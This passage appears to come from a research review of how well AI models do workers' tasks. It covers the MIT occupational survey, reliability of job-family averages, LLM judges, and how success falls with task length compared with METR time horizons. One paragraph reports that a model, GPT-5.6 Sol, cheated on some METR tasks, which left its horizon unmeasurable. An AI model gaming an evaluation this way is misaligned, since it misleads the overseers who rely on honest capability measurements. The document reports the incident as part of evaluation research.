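The job families rank in a different order when models have to answer questions from memory. Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj (2026), in *ORQA*, wrote 480 questions on 116 occupations from sources such as regulators and licensing bodies. One veterinary question is about the exposure limit for waste anesthetic gas. The best models got about 78–80% right for healthcare practitioners, but only 44–46% for installation, maintenance and repair, which comes first in the MIT survey. They got 36–43% for office and administrative support.

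These results don't contradict the survey. The MIT instances contain all the information a model needs, while Krishnan and colleagues tested whether models could recall facts they weren't given. A model can apparently turn a mechanic's notes into a good report and still fail to recall the relevant rule for the machine. Krishnan and colleagues also filtered out trivial questions, so the scores depend partly on how obscure the remaining ones are. With about four questions per occupation, their figures for single jobs are very rough. GPT-5.4 scored 0% for both actuaries and sheet metal workers, though it could surely answer some questions about each job.

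### How far to trust the differences

Although the survey is large, some job families had few raters. The Legal figure rests on 600 ratings of answers to about 120 instances. Each worker typically graded one instance, so the figure reflects the opinions of roughly 120 people. The figure for farming, fishing and forestry reflects the opinions of about 35.

If the 600 legal ratings were independent, the margin of error would be about 4 points either way. But each person rated five answers, and a strict grader is strict about all five. If each person's five ratings always agreed, the margin would be about 9 points. The actual margin is somewhere between, so the legal success rate could plausibly be anywhere from the mid-forties to the mid-fifties. Even with the 9-point margin, the top of the range is just below the survey average of 60%. The gap between construction and computing is also larger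 than chance would likely produce, but the gap between installation (69.0%) and construction (68.4%) is too small to be meaningful.

Comparing the paper's March and July versions provides a partial check on the ranking. The same seven families came last in both, with Legal at the bottom, and the rank correlation between the two lists is 0.88. Most of the large changes in rank were in families with few ratings. For example, farming rose from twelfth place to a tie for third when its number of ratings increased from 40 to 175.

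The two versions aren't independent, since they come from the same round of data collection. But if the later version still includes all the earlier ratings, subtracting them isolates the newer ones. The newer ratings average about 52% for legal work (350 ratings), 55% for computing and 67% for construction. The division between the two groups of job families therefore also appears among new workers and mostly new tasks.

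### Families, models and individual workers

Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, examined how much of the variation in workers' scores depends on the job. Both also worked on the MIT survey, so this is not an independent check. They started with an extract of 45,796 ratings and set aside 4,501 as a test sample that shared no tasks or workers with the rest. They call the resulting data and tests O*NET-BENCH.

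In the test sample, job family accounts for 2.7% of the variance in scores. The model that wrote the answer accounts for 5.8%, a small share given that the models range from Llama 2 to GPT-5. Most of the variance comes from other sources, such as the particular instance, the particular answer, and the mood or standards of the person grading it.

Job families can differ in average success rate even if job family explains only a small share of the variance. If one construction output and one computing output were drawn at random, at the survey's success rates the construction output alone would be usable in about 30% of draws, and the computing output alone in about 18%. In the remaining 52%, both or neither would be usable. Construction does better on average, but knowing the job family helps little in predicting whether a single output is usable.

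Occupation explains 14.5% of the variance and the individual task explains 22.7%. The task figure is higher partly because there are more tasks than occupations, and splitting data into more groups always explains more variance, even if the groups are meaningless. If the 4,501 ratings were independent, random labels would explain about 7% of the variance with 307 occupations and about 11% with 515 tasks. The actual chance figures are higher because one person's five ratings tend to be similar.

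### Why single occupations are so uncertain

To find out which averages would hold up in a repeat survey, Lyu and Thompson used split-half reliability. They randomly divided the workers in each group into two halves, calculated the average score from each half, and checked whether groups that did well in one half also did well in the other. For occupations, the median correlation between the halves was 0.049. Half the workers give a less precise average than all of them, so a standard correction, the Spearman–Brown formula, adjusts the figure upward:

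reliability = 2 × 0.049 ÷ (1 + 0.049) = 0.093

A reliability of 0 would mean that the averages contain nothing but noise.

| Level | Reliability in the test sample |
|---|---|
| Job family | 0.73 |
| Occupation | 0.09 |
| Task | 0.07 |

Occupation averages have a reliability of 0.09, so an occupation that scores one point above the rest on the nine-point scale should score only about a tenth of a point above them in a repeat survey of the same size. A job family with the same lead should keep about 0.7 of a point. The family averages therefore contain real information, but a ranking of single occupations from this sample would be mostly noise. For example, ratings from a handful of graders are weak evidence that models are better at paralegals' work than at title examiners'.

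The main problem is that each occupation has few ratings. The median occupation in the test sample has two instances, which usually means two workers. Lyu and Thompson also repeatedly resampled the instances to see how reliably the sample shows whether workers in each occupation accept more than half of the outputs. The answer was stable for only 102 of the 307 occupations.

The full survey's averages should be more reliable than the test sample's. The full survey has roughly six times as many ratings per occupation, for which the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of a little under 0.4. For job families, which have over thirteen times as many ratings as in the test sample, the formula gives about 0.97. These rough extrapolations assume that the additional ratings behave like those in the test sample, and the figure for occupations is especially uncertain because it starts from a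 correlation close to zero. Even at a reliability of 0.4, more than half of the variation between occupations' averages would be noise.

Even when reliability is high, differences between job families could reflect how strict the graders are rather than how well the models perform. If lawyers are generally stricter than mechanics, splitting the lawyers into two halves will produce low scores in both, and reliability will be high. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need several people to grade the same output, ideally including some from outside the occupation.

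In the first version of their paper, Mertens and colleagues warned that their sample probably overrepresents occupations that are easy to survey. If occupations that are hard to survey are also hard to automate, the overall success rate is too high. The same bias could exist within an occupation, since a busy trial lawyer is less likely to be on Prolific than one between jobs. The ratings are also not weighted by employment, so neither the 60% average nor the job family averages describe the typical American worker's tasks.

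### When models replace the workers as judges

Having thousands of experienced workers grade outputs is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a language model instead. They usually choose a model by checking whether it ranks answers in the same order as people do. Lyu and Thompson give an example of why this isn't enough. A worker with paralegal experience scores five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and a model scores them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The two agree perfectly on the order, but the worker accepts three of the summaries and the model accepts none.

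The study tested 33 judging setups, most built from one of seven models. In the basic version, the prompt tells the model it is a worker in the occupation with a certain amount of experience, shows it the task and one answer, and asks it to fill in the same survey. Other setups show the model all the answers to a task instance at once, add examples that real workers have graded, combine several judges, or use a model with extra training on workers' ratings.

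On the same outputs, the setups passed anywhere from 3.0% to 97.9%, while the workers passed 61.1%. These are some of the results:

| Judge | Average score compared with workers | Outputs scored 7 or higher | Pairs in the workers' order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | – | 61.1% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −3.23 | 3.0% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answers together with examples | −2.09 | 28.3% | 61.9% |
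| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.12 | 78.4% | 54.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.91 | 97.9% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with extra training, one answer at a time | +1.21 | 89.8% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with extra training, answers together with examples | −0.65 | 51.0% | 65.8% |
| Word-based formula | −0.05 | 43.5% | 64.3% |

The last column covers pairs of answers that the worker scored differently. Guessing would get 50% of them right, and a tie counts as half right. Llama scored nearly every output 8, so it accepted almost all of them and was almost useless for ranking them.

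The word-based formula is a simple statistical model that predicts a score from the words in the answer, without using the task or the occupation. It ranked answers nearly as well as the best language model. It had an advantage because Lyu and Thompson fitted it to 36,649 worker ratings, while most of the language models were given few or none. Still, if language models barely beat this formula as judges, they are probably relying heavily on surface features such as length and vocabulary.

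When GPT-OSS-120B scored the outputs, its average score was within 0.12 points of the workers' average, but it passed 17 percentage points more of the outputs. Its scores were bunched near the passing threshold, so a small shift moved many of them across it.

Workers rated more than half of the sampled outputs acceptable in 68.7% of occupations, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so in one occupation out of 307.

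A setup that ranks answers better can be worse at comparing jobs. When the specially trained version of Qwen was given all the answers together, along with examples, it put 65.8% of pairs in the workers' order, up from 59.6% when it was given them one at a time. But the correlation between its average scores for occupations and the workers' averages fell from 0.25 to 0.09. A likely reason is that a model given five answers at once scores them more against each other and less on whether the whole set is good or bad. Lyu and Thompson set criteria for this pattern in advance and found it again in a separate sample, but only for this one trained model.

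With enough worker ratings, a judge's scores can be corrected so that its overall pass rate matches the workers'. However, always predicting the workers' average pass rate, without using the judge, works just as well for this. After correction, the best judge still explained only 8.5% of the variation in individual workers' scores. Lyu and Thompson also used the judges to supplement a small number of human ratings, which made the estimates at most about 4% more precise.

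Neither the workers' ratings nor the models' ratings are a neutral standard. Each answer has only one human rating, and a capable model may detect mistakes that someone reading five answers for a survey misses. Claude Opus 4.7 scored the answer lower than the worker did 86% of the time, and some of those lower scores may well be correct. But if the true success rate were 3%, experienced workers would be wrong about most of the outputs they called usable, which seems unlikely.

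*InsightPro* (2026) reports better agreement between a model and human judges. Three experts scored 72 research ideas, and GPT-6 Astra's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with theirs, about the same as the experts' correlation with each other (0.57). GPT-6 Astra is much newer than any of the judges in O*NET-BENCH, and a stronger model may be a better judge. But correlation, like ranking, doesn't show whether a judge's scores are too high or too low overall. The correlation would be the same if GPT-6 Astra had scored every idea two points lower.

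*BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, comes closer to checking the level of the scores. On average, the model judge's scores were within 0.01 points of those from human reviewers who graded blind. Model judges agreed with people most where the grading criteria were structured. Workers in the MIT survey had only a short description of each score, and "usable without edits" can be read in many ways. A detailed marking scheme might therefore have brought the models' scores closer to the workers'.

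The German results also give reason for caution about using models to grade other models. GPT-5.4-mini met the researchers' standard for replacing a human expert when it graded solutions written by people, but not when it graded solutions written by language models. The human sample was small, with five reviewers in the blind comparison and one expert in the grading test. But every output in the MIT survey came from a language model, the case where GPT-5.4-mini did worse.

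## How success changes with task length within each job family

The success rates for the job families average over tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to more than a week. To see how much length matters, Mertens and colleagues fitted a single curve to all the ratings in the MIT survey:

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log10(task length in minutes)

For a one-hour task, log10(60) is 1.78, so the log-odds are 0.54 and the predicted success rate is 63%. For a ten-hour task, the log-odds are 0.27 and the predicted rate is 57%. Starting from the survey average of 60%, making a task ten times as long lowers the predicted rate by about 6.6 points. The curve matches the data only if task length is measured in minutes. The predicted rate for a task of median length (2.75 hours) is then 60%, the same as the survey average, while using hours would give 71%.

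Most of the tasks fall on a fairly flat stretch of this curve. About a tenth of the ratings are for tasks of half an hour or less, where the curve predicts 65% success, and about a tenth are for tasks of 25 hours or more, where it predicts 54%. So predicted success falls by about 11 points when tasks are fifty times longer.

### Time horizons on a flat curve

The curve also gives time horizons, the task lengths at which a model reaches a given success rate. The average model in the survey has a horizon of about 100 hours at 50% success, 3 hours at 60%, 4 minutes at 70%, and less than 3 seconds at 80%. The last figure is an extrapolation, because hardly any of the tasks take less than six minutes. In practice, the average model doesn't reach 80% success at any task length in the survey.

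These horizons are sensitive to small changes in the success rate. If the workers had been slightly stricter, so that the log-odds of success were 0.1 lower at every length, success rates would have been only about 2.5 points lower. But the 50% horizon would have fallen from 100 hours to 43, and the 60% horizon from 3 hours to 80 minutes.

Task length predicts average success rates much better than it predicts whether a single output will succeed. When Mertens and colleagues sorted the tasks into ten groups by length, length explained 91% of the variation in the groups' average success rates. With 82 narrower groups, it explained 37%. For single ratings, using length improves the fit by only about half a percent over predicting a 60% chance of success every time. A firm can therefore infer very little about whether a model's answer will be usable from how long the task takes people.

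### Could the true slope be steeper?

The standard error of the pooled slope is 0.017, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain it. The slope is also nearly the same whether workers estimated the task's length before reading the answers (−0.26) or afterwards (−0.27). The timing could have mattered because reading five bad answers might make a worker think the task is longer.

The order of the answers seems to matter more. The survey showed the five answers in a fixed order until early February 2026, and the slope in those data is −0.36. In the data collected after the researchers began shuffling the answers, the slope is −0.24. It isn't obvious why a fixed order would make task length matter more, so the difference may come from the tasks or workers in each part of the data.

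A bigger concern is that each task's length is one worker's estimate. Random errors in these estimates flatten the curve, because some short tasks get counted as long and some long tasks as short. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, found a much steeper slope of −1.08, mainly on software tasks. Mertens and colleagues simulated how large the errors would have to be to flatten that slope to −0.27. They concluded that the typical worker would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5, which they consider implausible.

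However, the simulation apparently treats the reported lengths as the true ones and adds errors to them. The reported lengths already contain the workers' errors, so the true lengths must be less spread out than the reported ones. A rough calculation that allows for this gives a necessary error of a factor of about 2.4, such as guessing almost two and a half hours for a one-hour task. That is a large error for a typical worker, but not an absurd one for someone judging a scenario they have just read on a screen. If the typical error were a factor of 1.5 instead, the true slope would be about −0.32.

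### Crashing waves and rising tides

Mertens and colleagues use the slope to distinguish two ways automation could arrive. In a "crashing wave", the curve is steep, so models almost always succeed on tasks below a certain length and almost always fail on longer ones. As models improve, that length increases, and they quickly become reliable at tasks they almost always failed before. In a "rising tide", the curve is flat, and the same improvement raises success a little on tasks of every length. Murray, in *How will AI automation hit*, quotes Mertens comparing the two to standing on a beach, where a wave knocks a few people over but a tide comes up around everyone.

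Suppose a new model can do tasks ten times as long as its predecessor could at any given success rate. On the survey's curve, the success rate on a task that the predecessor completed 50% of the time would rise to 57%. On a hypothetical curve with a slope of −3, it would rise to 95%, but the success rate on a task a hundred times as long would rise only from about 0.2% to 5%.

The survey's slope is much closer to a rising tide, which means that progress isn't concentrated at a particular task length, but it could still be sudden for individual tasks. Thompson (2026), in *We lead MIT's FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, points out that a two-thirds success rate might mean that models do some tasks well every time and others poorly, or that they succeed at any given task only some of the time. Thompson, who directs the group behind the survey, still describes progress as a rising tide.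 But if most tasks are nearly always solved or nearly always failed, a steady rise in the average consists of many separate jumps, and the change would be sudden for a worker, such as a paralegal, whose main task has just become automatable.

An average success rate of two-thirds could mean that models always succeed on two-thirds of tasks and never on the rest, or that they have a two-thirds chance on every task. Running the same model twice on each task would help to distinguish these cases, because both runs would succeed 67% of the time in the first case and 44% in the second. In the survey, each model answered each instance only once, so the data can't show which case is closer to the truth.

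### Steps that all have to go right

Why would longer tasks fail more often at all? Mertens and colleagues offer one possible account, though they stress that their results don't depend on it. A task contains a number of critical steps, N, that must all go right in sequence. This number grows with the task's length, T:

N = N₀ × T^γ

If γ is 1, a task ten times as long has ten times as many critical steps. If γ is close to 0, long tasks have only slightly more critical steps than short ones.

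A model gets through some number of steps, B, before its first fatal mistake, and it succeeds if B is at least N. How far it gets depends on the model, the kind of work and luck:

log10(B) = model's skill + effect of the field + luck

The luck term follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose width depends on a number σ. The chance that such a quantity clears a threshold has log-odds that fall in a straight line as the threshold rises, by 1/σ for each unit. The threshold here is log10(N), which equals log10(N₀) + γ × log10(T). Putting these together gives the same form as the fitted curve:

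log-odds of success = (skill + field − log10(N₀)) / σ − (γ/σ) × log10(T)

So the length slope is −γ/σ. On this account, a steep slope means longer tasks have many more steps that depend on each other, and a better language model shifts the whole curve up.

The data determine only the ratio of γ to σ. A flat slope can therefore mean that longer tasks have few extra critical steps, or that luck matters a great deal. Erratic grading would also count as luck, since a worker who rejects good answers at random makes success depend less on length and everything else. Two job families whose work has the same structure could therefore have different slopes because their graders differ.

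The survey's slope allows for only a small increase in critical steps as tasks get longer. If critical steps grew in proportion to length, σ would have to be about 3.7 to produce that slope. The same model, doing the same kind of work, would then get over 100 million times as far at the 75th percentile of luck as at the 25th, which isn't credible. With a σ of 1, the ratio is about 160, which is still large, and a task ten times as long has only 1.9 times as many critical steps. That may describe the survey fairly well, because every scenario takes about 150 words and every answer at most 700. Designing a leadership program takes a person a week, but describing one in 700 words may take a model only a few more steps than describing a training session.

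*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a simpler model, in which each minute a person would need for a task adds the same risk of failure. Doubling a task's length then squares the success rate. Starting from the survey's 63% at one hour, this model would give 40% at two hours and 1% at ten, whereas the curve fitted to the survey is still at 57% at ten hours. If the survey's tasks are chains of equally risky steps, the risk per step must differ a lot from task to task.

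Ord notes that mixing tasks with different failure rates would flatten the overall success curve. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per hour and the other half carry 50%. The average success rate is 74.5% at one hour and 45% at ten hours. If every task instead carried a 25.5% risk per hour, the average would be the same at one hour but only 5% at ten hours. The mixture's success rate falls more slowly because nearly all the long tasks that succeed come from the low-risk half.

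*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves more generally that any curve of this form with a slope shallower than about −2.3 is compatible with a risk of failure that falls, stays constant or rises as a model works through a task. The survey's slope, −0.27, is much shallower than that. A flat curve therefore can't show that models recover from their mistakes or that mistakes don't accumulate.

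Zhao also found that steps can get harder in longer tasks. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, worked through a chain of simple calculations, each using the previous result. When the task had 24 steps, the model got all 24 right in 697 of 800 runs (87%). When the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step task, it got them all right in 573 of 800 runs (72%). Most of the difference seems to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, not from producing more steps. The formula from Mertens and colleagues has no separate term for this, so a steep slope could reflect harder steps as well as more of them.

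### Slopes in the 22 job families

The table shows the slopes that Mertens and colleagues estimated separately for each job family. The last column gives the range within about two standard errors of each estimate.

| Job family | Average length (hours) | Slope | Standard error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Care and Service | 2.9 | −0.39 | 0.11 | −0.61 to −0.17 |
| Architecture and Engineering | 21.3 | −0.34 | 0.08 | −0.50 to −0.18 |
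| Computer and Mathematical | 20.2 | −0.29 | 0.06 | −0.41 to −0.17 |
| Management | 16.8 | −0.28 | 0.06 | −0.40 to −0.16 |
| Life, Physical, and Social Science | 16.3 | −0.24 | 0.07 | −0.38 to −0.10 |
| Community and Social Service | 11.2 | −0.24 | 0.11 | −0.46 to −0.02 |
| Sales and Related | 4.8 | −0.18 | 0.08 | −0.34 to −0.02 |
| Arts, Design, Entertainment, Sports, and Media | 14.1 | −0.18 | 0.06 | −0.30 to −0.06 |
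| Business and Financial Operations | 13.7 | −0.18 | 0.06 | −0.30 to −0.06 |
| Protective Service | 5.8 | −0.15 | 0.12 | −0.39 to 0.09 |
| Educational Instruction and Library | 7.5 | −0.15 | 0.06 | −0.27 to −0.03 |
| Office and Administrative Support | 3.2 | −0.14 | 0.07 | −0.28 to 0.00 |
| Transportation and Material Moving | 1.4 | −0.10 | 0.14 | −0.37 to 0.17 |
| Healthcare Practitioners and Technical | 3.8 | −0.06 | 0.07 | −0.20 to 0.08 |
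| Construction and Extraction | 12.1 | −0.04 | 0.18 | −0.39 to 0.31 |
| Production | 3.3 | −0.03 | 0.14 | −0.30 to 0.24 |
| Food Preparation and Serving Related | 2.4 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.25 to 0.23 |
| Healthcare Support | 1.3 | 0.05 | 0.18 | −0.30 to 0.40 |
| Installation, Maintenance, and Repair | 5.1 | 0.06 | 0.19 | −0.31 to 0.43 |
| Building and Grounds Cleaning and Maintenance | 6.6 | 0.07 | 0.25 | −0.42 to 0.56 |
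| Legal | 10.1 | 0.07 | 0.20 | −0.32 to 0.46 |
| Farming, Fishing, and Forestry | 4.5 | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.63 to 1.05 |

Taken at face value, the differences between job families are considerable. From a success rate of 60%, a tenfold increase in task length lowers the rate by 9.6 percentage points in personal care, 7.1 in computing and 1.4 among healthcare practitioners. The first version of the paper describes slopes that "differ sharply across job families".

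Whether a slope is statistically significant depends mostly on how many ratings the family has. The eleven families with slopes clearly below zero all have at least 1,770 ratings. Of the other eleven, ten have fewer than 1,500. For legal work, the estimate is slightly positive, but its range is −0.32 to 0.46, so length could matter as much for lawyers as for programmers, or not at all. Healthcare practitioners are the exception, with 5,235 ratings. Their range excludes the pooled slope of −0.27, which is fairly good evidence that length matters less for their tasks than for the survey as a whole.

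Cochran's Q, a standard method for comparing estimates of differing precision, tests whether the slopes vary more than chance would produce. The average slope, with more weight given to the more precise estimates, is −0.19. The test divides each family's distance from this average by the family's standard error, squares the result, and adds up the squares. Personal care, for example, is 0.20 below the average, or 1.8 standard errors, so it contributes about 3.4. Legal work is 0.26 above the average but has a larger standard error, so it contributes only 1.7.

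If all 22 families had the same true slope, these contributions should add up to about 21. They add up to about 29, and chance alone would produce a total at least that large about 11% of the time. Every range in the table includes −0.19. The results are therefore compatible with a single slope for all job families, though they don't prove it. The best estimate of the standard deviation of the true slopes is about 0.05, which would put most families between about −0.30 and −0.08.

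The change in the estimates between versions also suggests that much of the spread is noise. In the first version, the statistically significant slopes ranged from −0.25 to −0.93. With three and a half times as many ratings, the steepest slope is now −0.39.

A test across 22 families, half of them small, can easily miss a real pattern, but a coarser comparison shows one. The seven families with the lowest success rates, which are mostly professional, have an average slope of −0.24, while the other fifteen average −0.13. A gap that large would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time, and slopes within each group vary about as much as expected by chance. The evidence is weaker than the 0.3% figure suggests because the grouping comes from the same data, although it is based on success rates and not slopes.

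Even if the gap is real, it may not come from how sequential the work is. Tasks in the seven professional families average 10 to 21 hours, and tasks in most of the other families are shorter. If task lengths also vary less within those other families, errors in workers' time estimates would hide more of the variation and flatten the slopes more. Personal care has the steepest slope, which also weakens the sequential explanation, since it is hard to see why personal care would involve longer chains of dependent steps than engineering. But the range for its slope is −0.61 to −0.17, so it may not be the steepest.

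### Separating length from occupation

The pooled slope of −0.27 is steeper than the average slope within families because it mixes the effect of length with differences between kinds of work. Engineers' tasks average 21 hours and 55% of the outputs are usable, while healthcare support tasks average 1.3 hours and 68% are usable. Fitting one curve to both families would make length look important even if it had no effect within either one.

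To separate the effect of task length from differences between occupations, Mertens and colleagues compared tasks within the same occupation. After they adjusted for which model wrote the answer and for the workers' age, education, income and other characteristics, the slope of success against task length was −0.25. It shrank to −0.17 when they also gave each occupation its own baseline. From a starting point of 60%, a tenfold increase in length then lowers the success rate by 4.1 percentage points instead of 6.1. About a third of the fall in success across the pooled tasks therefore seems to come from occupations with longer tasks having lower success rates, whether because their work is harder for models or because their workers grade more strictly.

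Errors in the length estimates could also explain some of this shrinkage. Tasks within an occupation are more alike in length than tasks in general, so errors account for more of the measured differences between them. The true slope within an occupation is probably somewhat steeper than −0.17, but it is unlikely to be zero, since random errors in the estimates can't create a slope.

Task length can matter much more when it is measured in actions the model has to take. *InteractiveWorld* (2026), a test environment for interactive assistants, measured each task's length by the number of actions in the best known solution. Eight models attempted 120 tasks in six groups of similar tasks. Within a group, the average success rate fell by 43 points from the shortest task to the longest, with a margin of error of about 15 points. The within-occupation slope in the MIT survey implies a fall of about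 7 points between a half-hour task and a 25-hour one. The *InteractiveWorld* result is also only an association, and the longer tasks may have been harder in other ways.

### Larger models and newer models

Larger models and newer models both do better in the survey, but in different places on the curve. These are the success rates that the fitted curves imply, with models above 100 billion parameters counted as large and models from 2025 counted as new:

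| Task length | Small | Large | Gain from size | Older | Newer | Gain from newer release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 65% | 74% | 10 points | 65% | 72% | 8 points |
| 1 hour | 59% | 67% | 9 points | 58% | 66% | 9 points |
| 10 hours | 53% | 60% | 7 points | 51% | 60% | 9 points |
| 100 hours | 48% | 52% | 5 points | 44% | 53% | 9 points |

The advantage of large models over small ones is half as big on the longest tasks in the table as on the shortest. The advantage of newer models over older ones is about the same at every length, with slopes of −0.27 for the newer group and −0.28 for the older one. Both patterns hold when Mertens and colleagues analyze model size and release date together, and when they count only outputs at least as good as an average worker's.

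The researchers suggest that long tasks may require extra training in combining subtasks, which increasing a model's size doesn't provide. If newer models have had more of this training, that would explain why they improve on long tasks as well. This is plausible, but the survey has no data on how the models were trained.

The comparison by model size is also rough, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of most of their models and many of the classifications are therefore estimates. GPT-OSS-120B counts as large even though it uses only about 5 billion of its parameters at a time. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) found in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* that scale was the main driver of performance among the leading models, while technical progress mattered more for making small models better. Some of the gain from newer release dates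 could therefore come from more computing power in training rather than better technique, and a split at 100 billion parameters would only partly capture that difference.

Among the leading models of each quarter, the log-odds of success rose by 0.41 per year of release date, or about 10 percentage points a year for a task with a 50% success rate. The slope for these models is −0.31, so after a year of progress they succeed as often on tasks about 22 times as long. This means the time horizon doubles every 2.7 months. Mertens and colleagues prefer to describe progress by the change in success rates, because when the curve is flat, a small improvement in success rates multiplies the horizon. They found no significant change in the slope over time, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a gradual flattening or steepening.

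The researchers compared old and new models on tasks that both had answered, to see whether newer models had improved evenly across job families. The gains were similar in most families, with a few exceptions, but the estimates are more precise for families with more ratings. Management has 6,510 ratings, so its gain should be accurate to within about 3 points. Legal work has only 600, so its margin of error is about 8 points, nearly as large as the average gain of 9. Models could have made almost no progress on legal tasks, or nearly twice as much as on other tasks, and the survey might not detect the difference.

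## Why software tests show a steeper fall with task length

In tests by METR, models that almost always finish five-minute software tasks usually fail ten-hour ones. Over the same range of lengths, the MIT survey found that success rates fell by only about 12 percentage points for models from 2025. Part of the gap comes from how the two groups measured length and success, and part may come from differences between software and other work. If those differences explain most of the gap, software results are a poor guide to other occupations.

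### How METR measures a time horizon

The suite that METR used until autumn 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how it works. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result. Software professionals attempt the tasks against the clock, typically about four attempts per task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as the task's length. For the 29% of tasks without a valid measurement, often because too few people succeeded, METR uses an expert's estimate.

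The people METR hires are new to each project. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to a new hire or a freelancer and warns that someone who already knew the code would probably need less time.

Each model then makes six attempts at every task, using tools. METR fits a separate curve for each model:

log-odds of success = α − β × log2(task length)

The log2 term rises by one whenever the task length doubles, so β is the drop in the log-odds of success per doubling. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the log-odds are zero, which is about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. With METR's average β of roughly 0.6, GPT-5 should succeed on about 67% of one-hour tasks.

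In software, at least, the smooth curve of success rate against task length averages over many tasks that a model either can or can't do, so a 50% success rate doesn't mean even odds on every task. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of all model–task pairs had the same result on every attempt, while a standard fit predicted about 60%.

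### Current horizons

In January 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours soon afterwards. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

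Some models have no usable horizon estimate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these numbers robust.

### The slopes on one scale

METR reports slopes per doubling and Mertens and colleagues report them per tenfold increase. Ten is about 3.32 doublings, so multiplying METR's slopes by 3.32 puts them on the MIT scale. The table shows how far the log-odds of success fall:

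| Measurement | Fall per doubling | Fall per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, average of each model's own curve | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| METR's tasks, one curve for all models | 0.33 | 1.08 |
| METR's minimum for a meaningful horizon | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| MIT survey, steepest job family (personal care) | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| MIT survey, one curve for all models | 0.08 | 0.27 |

For the second row, Mertens and colleagues re-estimated METR's data. They compare this figure with their own and find that the fall with task length is four times as steep for software.

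In terms of success rates, the difference looks like this. The METR column assumes that GPT-5's curve has the average slope, and the MIT column covers models from 2025:

| Task length | METR's tasks, GPT-5 | MIT survey, newer models |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 95% | 72% |
| 1 hour | 67% | 66% |
| 10 hours | 22% | 60% |
| 100 hours | 4% | 53% |

The two sources nearly agree only at one hour. Very few of METR's tasks were long enough to check the last row.

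The minimum slope of 0.25, equivalent to 0.83 per tenfold increase in task length, comes from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, a comparison of benchmarks from July 2025. If more than half of the models on a benchmark had slopes below it, METR considered the link with length too weak for a horizon to mean much. All 22 job families in the MIT survey fall below this minimum by more than chance would explain, since the steepest end of any family's 95% range is 0.63 per tenfold. By METR's standard, then, the survey's 100-hour horizon shouldn't be quoted as a measure of what models can do. The exact minimum is a convention, but having one is sound because small changes in success rates shift the horizon much more when the slope is shallow. A rise of 0.1 in the log-odds of success lengthens the horizon by about 12% on METR's average curve and more than doubles it on the survey's.

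### Horizons outside software

The horizons in METR's July 2025 comparison of nine existing benchmarks are now out of date, but they still show how much horizons can differ between kinds of work. On science questions, contest mathematics and programming, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months.

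The gap in computer use may have had little to do with long chains of reasoning. In OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks, 75% of the failures examined were traced to inaccurate mouse clicks. For several benchmarks, METR also had only an overall score rather than results for individual tasks. A slope can't be estimated from an overall score, so METR assumed the software value of 0.6. The comparison therefore can't show that success in those domains falls with length as it does in software.

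Questions about videos were the clearest exception. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If the short videos averaged one minute and the long ones 45, the log-odds of success fell by about 0.5 per tenfold increase in length, still a steeper fall than in the MIT survey. METR also ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from another benchmark, which marks the relevant parts of each video. Each doubling in the length of those parts was associated with a drop of about 0.9 percentage points in its success rate, which was compatible with no effect.

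METR suspects that a longer video doesn't add steps to answering a question about it, because the question stays the same size. The MIT survey's design is similar, since its scenarios and answers stay short however long the task is.

METR's November 2026 update also covered tasks that a program can't score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results don't include a time horizon, but they suggest that a model with a week-long horizon in software can fail at much shorter work when success depends on judgment.

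### Pooling and missing short tasks

Averaging over models of very different ability can produce a curve that is flatter than any single model's. GPT-4's horizon on METR's tasks is about 4 minutes. Suppose GPT-4 and GPT-5 both have a slope of −2.0 per tenfold increase in task length. On ten-minute tasks they would succeed 31% and 91% of the time, for an average of 61%. On hundred-minute tasks they would succeed 6% and 57% of the time, for an average of 31%. A single curve through those averages has a slope of only about −1.2 over that range.

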